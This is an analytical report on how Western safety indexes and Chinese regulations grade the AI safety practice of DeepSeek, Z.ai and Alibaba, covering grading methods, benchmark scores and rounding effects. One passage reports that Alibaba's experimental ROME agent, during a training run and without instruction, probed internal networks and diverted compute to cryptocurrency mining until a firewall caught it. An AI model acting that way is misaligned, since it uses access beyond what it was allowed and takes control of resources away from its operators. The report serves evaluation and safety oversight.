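# How Chinese AI developers' safety practice is graded in Western and Chinese evaluations

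## Background: the companies, the evaluators and Chinese AI rules

Several organisations outside China grade AI companies on how they handle the risks of their products. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. Chinese institutes and regulators also assess AI models, but they mostly look at different risks and write for different readers. How much a low Western grade reveals about a Chinese company depends on what the graders could see and what Chinese law already required of the company.

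### The companies

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 shocked investors so badly that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and said it was three to six months behind the leading models.

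Z.ai, a Beijing company called Zhipu AI until 2025, makes the GLM models and is listed in Hong Kong. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that its GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark and closed the gap in coding. Z.ai held back the model's weights at launch. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and reports on AI safety in China, says this is the first time he knows of that a Chinese lab has publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

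Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen family, which by September 2025 had become the most downloaded family of language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Its Qwen3.7-Max is among the top models built in China, according to the newsletter issue *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place*. Western graders usually assess the company's cloud division, Alibaba Cloud. The assessments also repeatedly cover the start-ups Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax, and the large internet companies ByteDance and Tencent.

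All of these developers have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company can filter what passes through its own app, but it can't do this for a copy running on someone else's computer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged this limit for GLM-5.3. The limit matters more when models are capable, and the Chinese models now trail the frontier by months, or perhaps not at all in cybersecurity.

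### Three kinds of assessment

A practice index rates what a company does and publishes about safety. The main example is the Future of Life Institute's index, for which seven experts read a file of evidence on each company, arranged under 37 indicators, and assign letter grades. Much of the file concerns process, such as whether the company ran dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), whether it let outsiders test the model before release, and whether its staff can safely report concerns.

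Transparency indexes, such as Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measure only how much a company discloses about its models. A company can therefore earn credit for fully disclosing a poor procedure.

A model test examines the model rather than the company's documents, for instance by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. One Chinese example is the AI Safety Benchmark of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT launched the benchmark in April 2024 and recruits participants through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the same ministry, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The first version covered the ethics of science and technology, data security and content security.

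A company can do well on one of these evaluations and badly on another because they draw on different evidence. A developer that trains its model carefully and publishes nothing will pass a model test and fail a practice index. Results also differ in this way within the AI Safety Index. Its section on current harms relies heavily on model tests run by others, and Z.ai and Alibaba finished above Meta there. On risk assessment, where reviewers look for evidence of the company's own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba each received an F and Meta received a D+. The comparison is a little rough because the current-harms section also covers privacy, watermarking and military work.

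A developer's transparency also does not always match its safety practice. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the most capable models as the least transparent, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the organisations that no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes. Those three companies also hold the top three places in the AI Safety Index. An open-weight developer discloses a model's parameter count by releasing its weights, but may not report whether anyone tested the model for help with bioweapons.

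### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI through rules for particular kinds of service rather than a general AI law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of the field, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and those on synthetic text, voice and images, in force since January 2023. Both sets of rules require a provider to file its algorithms with the regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

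The Chinese rule most relevant to chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other central bodies in July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, 2023). They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Before launching such a service, a company must run a safety self-assessment, which includes testing the model on a bank of questions. Officials also get access to the model before launch to verify its performance, and both the provincial office and the national regulator must approve. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) likens the process to a licensing regime.

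English accounts often use "registration" for two procedures that have separate names in Chinese. Filing (备案) is the full procedure for a model-based service. Registration in the strict sense (登记) is for an app that only calls a model someone else has already filed, and the local office handles it. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on the subject, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing.

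The content of the self-assessment now follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to pornography and harmful falsehoods;
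- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, among them infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which count mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refreshes it monthly. At least 90 percent of the answers it samples must contain none of the 31 risks. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, for minimum totals of 850 and 280, which suggests that the first two groups take priority. In a separate test of refusals, the model must decline the questions in one set of at least 500 and answer those in another. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history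 and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses every political subject also does badly. Other clauses cover development. The company may not train on a data source if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy", must inspect the model for backdoors, and must have a mechanism for repeating the assessment after important updates.

None of the 31 entries mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control (the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct it). Instructions for making a pathogen might fall under the entries on promoting terrorism or harming another person's health. Even so, the test counts such content in sampled answers, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tries to find the most that a skilled and persistent user could get out of the model.

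TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had already raised the omitted risks in a February 2024 technical document, which urged providers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. In a talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out that neither this document nor the first draft of the national standard specified concrete tests for these risks. Ng also argued that regulators could easily add such tests to the existing self-assessment if they grew worried. They may be growing worried now. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

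The results of the self-assessment go to the regulator. The CAC's notice gives totals but no test scores. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The standard also says that users should be told the service's limits, what personal information it collects, and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses. A foreign reviewer who works from public documents can therefore confirm that a company passed the examination but can learn very little about what the examiners saw.

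It is less certain how strictly the rules are enforced. The standard is formally only recommended, although its stated purpose is to support filing. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the standard's stricter demands are enforceable amid fierce competition and rapid model releases. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped to draft it. The regulator does, however, act against the market at large. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

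China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Watermarking is also among the Future of Life Institute's indicators, so this is one case where Chinese law requires something that a Western index rewards.

Rules in force since November 2025 require every network operator in China to report cybersecurity incidents above a set threshold, such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and others within four, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) explains. The reports go to the authorities. The rules concern breaches of networks and data, so they would not obviously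 apply if a chatbot talked a user through making a weapon but no system was breached.

All these duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Someone who downloads a Qwen or GLM model abroad and runs it privately is not using such a service, and the downloaded weights do not include the filters and monitoring that the standard requires of services.

### The word 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". The national standard's Chinese drafters used "security" in its English title, but CSET used "safety" in most of its translation, reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. Official usage has also varied. When a Communist Party plenum in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI 安全, the official English text used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents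 had used "security".

The meaning of 安全 is not always clear from context. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, one contributor observes that official language of this sort may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. This is a practical problem for anyone grading a company, because a Chinese firm that reports a large 安全 team may employ content moderators, network engineers, researchers on loss of control, or some mixture. A translator who writes "AI safety team" is guessing what the team does.

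### Three explanations of a low grade

A company may get a low grade because it does little safety work, because it discloses too little of the work it does, or because the graders look for work that Chinese rules and priorities do not call for. All three reasons can apply to one company, and much of what an index records is consistent with any of them.

Safety frameworks are published plans in which a company says how it will find severe risks, set thresholds and act when a model reaches one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A company without a published framework could have no plan, keep its plan internal, or treat the CAC's assessment as all the planning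 it needs.

Evidence of poor safety practice has to come from the model or from inside the company. If outside testers find that a model readily helps with cyberattacks, its developer cannot blame the result on unpublished documents, and if the testers are Chinese, it can hardly blame foreign norms. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports, for example, that CAICT tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber offence.

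If a grade reflects missing evidence rather than poor practice, it would change when the company answers a questionnaire or someone finds a Chinese-language document that the reviewers lacked, even if the company's practice stayed the same. Good results on model tests alongside a poor grade for process are weaker evidence of the same problem, since a developer can train a model to do well on a familiar benchmark without managing risk more broadly. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its reliance on public information makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor implementation. Missing evidence could more easily explain the grades of Alibaba and DeepSeek than that of Z.ai, because Z.ai returned the Institute's survey for the 2026 edition and the other two did not.

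If mismatched norms explained a Chinese company's low marks, it would lose most of its credit on items tied to foreign or voluntary arrangements, such as signing the EU's code of practice or reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process, and Chinese assessors would regard the missing work as unimportant. There is some sign of the latter on loss of control, which a late 2025 CAICT report acknowledges as a risk but ranks as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. But CAICT tests for cyber misuse and finds the safeguards inadequate, so a low Western mark there is much harder to attribute to foreign criteria.

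## Reading the AI Safety Index grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

The fourth AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. Several experts judged a file of evidence on each company, and two rounds of averaging turned their judgements into a letter grade. A low grade can result from what is in the file, how the experts weighed it, or occasionally how the averages convert to letters.

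### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index based on their models' 11 April rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and also considered continued investment and regional coverage. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in research. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date and could drop out of the next edition if V4 doesn't raise its ranking enough.

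The Institute's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that a company ran on its current flagship model, or let outsiders run.
- Current Harms (nine) covers scores on safety benchmarks, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the quality of the company's published plan for severe risks.
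- Existential Safety (four) covers strategy and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from public model documentation, research papers, company policies and press reports. The Institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so Z.ai's decision in August to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds came too late to affect its grade.

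The evidence goes into a grading sheet for each domain, with a column for each company and a short summary of the relevant Chinese rules. Seven reviewers read the sheets, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Not every reviewer grades every domain. In each domain they grade, reviewers give each company one letter and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. One reviewer might treat the absence of outside testing as decisive, while another worries more about weak internal tests.

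The sheets define the letters by absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. In Risk Assessment, a D means fragmented assessments with weak methods and no external review, and an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The F definition combines two different claims. An empty column shows that the company has published no credible assessment, but it is poor evidence on whether serious harm is under control.

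The Institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. The four Existential Safety indicators therefore count for as much together as the ten Information Sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would make up 1/24 of that reviewer's overall score and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

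### The grades over four editions

Z.ai (then Zhipu) has been in the Index since the first edition at the end of 2024. DeepSeek joined in Summer 2025, Alibaba in Winter 2025 and the French developer Mistral in Summer 2026.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
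| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| xAI | D- | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

These grades were still current on 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page listed the Summer 2026 edition as its latest. A fifth edition may come soon, since the Institute describes the Index as biannual and released the last winter edition on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

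Press reports of the older grades can be wrong, so they are worth checking against the scorecard. The day after the Winter 2025 release, Asianet News' *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) reported an F for both Zhipu and DeepSeek, although each had a D. It also put OpenAI and Google DeepMind a step too low. All of its grades match the Summer 2025 edition, so it was probably based on the old scorecard. Fortune (2025) correctly reported Ds or a D- for the five lowest companies. DeepSeek did get an F in the Summer 2026 edition, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed it with xAI and Mistral.

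DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F in a year. Changes in its safety practice may not fully explain this, because other things changed too. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers in Winter 2025; two left before the next edition and one joined. Current Harms gained two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Risk Assessment covers only the current flagship model, so the model examined changes between editions. Models also became much more capable in the first half of 2026, so a reviewer could reasonably take a missing test more seriously than before, even though the written standards are supposed to be absolute.

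### The reasons behind the domain grades

The Summer 2026 domain grades are as follows, with those of Winter 2025 in brackets.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (D+) | F (D) | F (D) | D+ (D) | D- (D) | F |
| Current Harms | C- (D) | C- (D+) | D- (D+) | D- (D+) | F (F) | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (D-) | D- (F) | F (F) | C- (D+) | D (D+) | F |
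| Existential Safety | F (F) | F (F) | F (F) | F (F) | F (F) | F |
| Governance and Accountability | F (D) | D- (D+) | F (D) | D+ (D) | F (D) | F |
| Information Sharing | D (C-) | D (D+) | D- (C-) | D+ (D-) | D (C) | D- |

All three Chinese companies fell furthest in Risk Assessment. The Future of Life Institute looked for dangerous-capability evaluations in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation of people. It found no mention of such evaluations for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It also found no bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) at any of the three companies.

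Z.ai's column has slightly more in it. The company indicated that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it did not describe those evaluations. It also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Institute excluded this figure as unrelated to risk assessment, yet it lists the same benchmark among Anthropic's tests for cyber risk. The difference in treatment is defensible because Anthropic used its result to judge how dangerous the model was, whereas Z.ai's figure appears in a technical report as a measure of ability. Still, Z.ai had measured a relevant capability and got little or no credit because it published no conclusion about the risk.

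Z.ai's own survey answer is more damaging, because the company said it had commissioned no external testing before releasing GLM-5. A low mark here rests on the company's own account, so an undiscovered document is unlikely to change it. In the previous edition, the Institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, so the newer model's record on external testing looks worse.

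The fall from D to F is harder to explain by a deterioration at DeepSeek and Alibaba. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute was already urging both to publish "system cards and basic model evaluations", which suggests that reviewers had little evidence then as well. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell in this domain, from B to C+, and only Meta rose. The panel may have been stricter, or more alarmed by the models of 2026, and this seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in what the two Chinese companies did.

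Every company missed some of the same requirements in this domain. The reviewers found no human uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a harmful task with and without the model's help. The sheets also record no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. The leading companies earned their C+ grades mostly for internal tests, outside testing before release and bug bounties.

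Z.ai and Alibaba did best in Current Harms, for which the Institute uses four collections of model tests run by others. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of harmful and discriminatory output. AIR-Bench, also hosted by Stanford, contains 5,694 harmful requests sorted into 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it properly refuses. TrustLLM measures qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covers six tests of misuse, honesty and harmful behaviour, on which a lower score is better.

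| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6-Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
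| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba's model scores highest on HELM Safety, and Z.ai's scores highest on AIR-Bench. One reviewer called Alibaba "stronger than expected" on benchmarks. These results suggest that Chinese developers do at least some safety training.

The averages need careful interpretation, though. GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that examines the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses too readily would tend to do badly there and well on AIR-Bench, where refusal is always the right answer. Alibaba's figure on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard excludes a test of how well AI agents resist attackers, for which Alibaba had no result. Higher scores on that test are worse, and other developers' scores were mostly high, so the omission probably makes Qwen look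 safer by comparison.

The same dashboard includes hazardous virology questions that a model ought to refuse. The scores appear to show the percentage of questions a model failed to refuse, since the average treats lower numbers as better. DeepSeek scored 100, Alibaba 99.5 and Z.ai 98.4. Gemini also scored 99.5, while Claude scored 42.3 and Grok 43.9. Both Chinese and American models can therefore have a respectable safety average and still answer nearly every dangerous question about viruses.

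These tests also can't show whether Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta, because Meta's flagship, Muse Spark, has no result on any of the four. Meta's D- had to come from other evidence, such as a New Mexico jury's order that it pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. xAI's benchmark results were close to Google's, but reviewers failed it because its Grok chatbot mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. Z.ai and Alibaba had less on their records to lower their grades.

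Alibaba's main incident involved ROME, an experimental agent that began probing internal networks during a training run and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The company's firewall caught the behaviour, and its researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers thought Alibaba had handled the incident properly and gave it credit for the disclosure. For Z.ai, the sheet lists a finding by a Chinese state cybersecurity centre that its Qingyan app collected more personal information than users had authorised.

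In DeepSeek's incident, a database open to anyone on the internet exposed more than a million records, including users' chats. The researchers who found it had to guess at contact addresses because the company had no security contact. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour of their message but never replied. The incident may help explain why DeepSeek finished a full letter below Z.ai in Current Harms. The Institute attributes the grade to benchmarks, on which it says DeepSeek and Mistral performed significantly worse than the others. That is plainly true of Mistral, but DeepSeek is clearly behind Z.ai only on AIR-Bench, where it still scores slightly higher than Google.

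DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their best models without any protection against tampering. This counts against them in this domain, although the privacy indicator gives credit for models that customers can run on their own machines. Alibaba keeps the weights of its best model private. The domain's new indicator on military use records US allegations that all three companies support the Chinese armed forces. Z.ai and Alibaba deny this, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. The allegations probably had little effect on the grades, since reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

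The Safety Frameworks domain assesses the contents of a company's safety framework, so a company without one can earn almost no credit. Reviewers had no published framework from any of the three companies, though this is disputed for Z.ai. All three have signed a Chinese industry pledge, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- instead of an F because reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

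The Chinese companies received an F in Existential Safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company scored above a D+. Reviewers graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher because of their research records and support for outside researchers, but found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". The reviewers described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

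The evidence is thinnest in Governance and Accountability. DeepSeek and Z.ai both got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for them, and others noted that neither company had any reported case of retaliation against a whistleblower. Alibaba got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. One reviewer described Alibaba's record as inconsistent with its policy, which implies that a policy exists, but in its recommendations, the Institute criticizes the company for having no clear whistleblowing channel. This evidence isn't enough to rank the three companies' internal cultures with any confidence.

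None of the three publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) or a specification of how its models should behave, both of which count toward the Information Sharing grade. Google DeepMind and Meta don't publish them either, but Google DeepMind still got a B-. Its higher grade evidently came from the other eight indicators, which include several voluntary schemes and a reply to the Institute's own survey.

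The Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same written recommendations, word for word: to publish a framework, move from deference to active safety research, and set up a whistleblower policy. Its recommendations to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to particular clauses and decisions. This difference follows naturally from how much each company publishes, but it leaves the Chinese developers with less to act on.

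### How much precision the scores have

On the Institute's scale, a C is 2.0, a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7. The Summer 2026 scorecard lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C and Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, although each score is closer to the next grade up. The scorecard seems to round every score down instead of to the nearest grade. The text of the same report calls OpenAI's score a C+.

This convention lowers the letter grades of all three Chinese companies. A D is worth 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 are closer to a D than to a D-, and DeepSeek's 0.47 is closer to a D- than to an F. If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade, Z.ai and Alibaba would get a D, DeepSeek and xAI would get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Either convention is acceptable, so DeepSeek's failing grade depends partly on a choice about rounding.

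An F also covers a wider range of scores than any other grade, from 0 up to 0.7. DeepSeek has four Fs and two D-s, and its overall score of 0.47 means its six domain scores add up to about 2.8. The two D-s add at most 2.0, because a score of 1.0 would have earned a D. The four Fs must therefore add at least about 0.8, so at least one reviewer gave DeepSeek a grade above F in a domain it failed.

Alibaba and Z.ai show the same effect. Alibaba's letter grade is as good as Z.ai's in five domains and better in Governance and Accountability, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. The fractions that the letters leave out must explain the difference. A gap this small is not meaningful, because one reviewer's small change could produce it. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from a D to a D+, that reviewer's score rises by 0.3, the domain average by 0.06 and the overall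 score by 0.01.

In Winter 2025 the five lowest companies lay within 0.19 points of each other, from xAI at 1.17 to Alibaba at 0.98. A company's score would rise by almost that much if every reviewer raised its grade in a single domain by one full letter. DeepSeek got the same D as xAI, which scored 0.15 higher, but a different grade from Alibaba, which scored 0.04 lower. Another panel could easily have ranked the five in a different order. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. This was not strictly true, because Z.ai scored 1.12 and Meta 1.10, but a lead of 0.02 is poor evidence that Z.ai was the safer company.

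Changes over time need the same caution. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points between the last two editions and has a downward arrow on the scorecard, while Alibaba's fell by 0.11 and has no arrow because it stayed within the range of a D-.

Larger gaps can support firmer conclusions. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three leaders, was 1.13 points ahead of Z.ai in Summer 2026, or more than a full letter grade per domain on average. No single reviewer or domain could produce such a difference. Meta led Z.ai by 0.44 points, with better grades in four domains and a worse one in Current Harms. This looks like a real difference in what the reviewers saw, though much of it concerns documents that Meta has published. DeepSeek trailed Z.ai by a similar margin, 0.41 points, which was also spread over several domains.

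Even when a gap between companies' grades is too large to be explained by chance, it may mostly reflect how much each company disclosed, because every reviewer worked from the same evidence. Averaging the grades balances out harsh and lenient reviewers, but it can't make up for evidence that none of them had.

### The limits that the Institute acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. This helps companies that publish a lot, because a detailed account of internal testing earns credit even if the tests were less thorough than they sound.

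The Institute also leaves out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. Omitting this spending hardly matters for DeepSeek and Z.ai, because they release their weights publicly. The Institute concedes that focusing on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture. This could affect the Chinese companies' grades in either direction, because so little is known about what happens inside them.

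On Current Harms, the Institute warns that benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate real harm, and it advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The C- grades of Z.ai and Alibaba are therefore less reassuring than they first appear. Only public incidents can count, and the sheets list far fewer for the Chinese companies than for OpenAI or Google. The Chinese companies' products may have caused less harm, or there may have been fewer lawsuits and investigations to expose it.

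The Institute also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. Readers could then tell whether DeepSeek's F in Governance and Accountability was unanimous or an average of quite different grades.

The evidence file also contains apparent errors, which the Institute does not discuss. Google's average on AIR-Bench, 0.77, is lower than all four component scores printed beneath it. Alibaba's entry on incidents describes a round-the-clock duty roster, emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours. It cites the company's survey answers, but Alibaba returned none. The answers may well be Z.ai's, since the Institute elsewhere praises Z.ai for its "meaningful incident-response infrastructure".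 If so, some reviewers may have credited the wrong company. The effect on the overall grades would be small, because this is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, but it could change the order of two companies separated by 0.01 points.

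## Comparing the grades with other Western ratings and government tests

The AI Safety Index combines evidence about what companies do and what they publish. Other Western sources separate the two more clearly. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the text of safety frameworks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests the models themselves.

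### Stanford's transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail. Some indicators bear directly on safety, such as whether the developer evaluated risks before release and published the results. Others cover how much water the training run used or what the model cost. The total is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the scores for particular groups of indicators are more useful.

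Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41 and a record 95 for IBM. Z.ai (then Zhipu) has no score because it did not respond to the researchers. The scores are for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, the companies' flagships in May 2025, which are older than the models in the latest AI Safety Index.

The Stanford researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public documents, as they did for Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. A company that writes its own report can release facts that no outsider could have found. On 59 percent of the indicators about data,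 computing power and other inputs, only self-reporting companies earned a point.

Wan and colleagues suspect that the companies that did not self-report are also less open in general. They compared the two groups on six items that anyone can verify from public sources, such as whether the weights are available to download. The self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5.

The fairest comparison for DeepSeek and Alibaba is with the four Western companies that Stanford treated the same way. The percentages below are the share of indicators in each group that earned the company a point.

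| Company and model | Total | Computing power | Basic model information | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
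| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Alibaba were ordinary in overall disclosure, ranking second and third of the six. DeepSeek finished one point ahead of Meta, which wrote its own report and scored 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Alibaba and DeepSeek look worse on safety. Anthropic also left Stanford's researchers to gather the information themselves, and they still found plenty of public material about its risk testing and safeguards, so non-participation alone can't explain Alibaba's zeros. DeepSeek described its model and hardware in some detail but wrote little about risk, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's disclosures.

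Western companies also often disclosed little or nothing about risk. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Google earned 20 percent on the risk indicators, the same as DeepSeek, although Google had submitted its own report. In the AI Safety Index published that same month, Google DeepMind got a C and DeepSeek a D.

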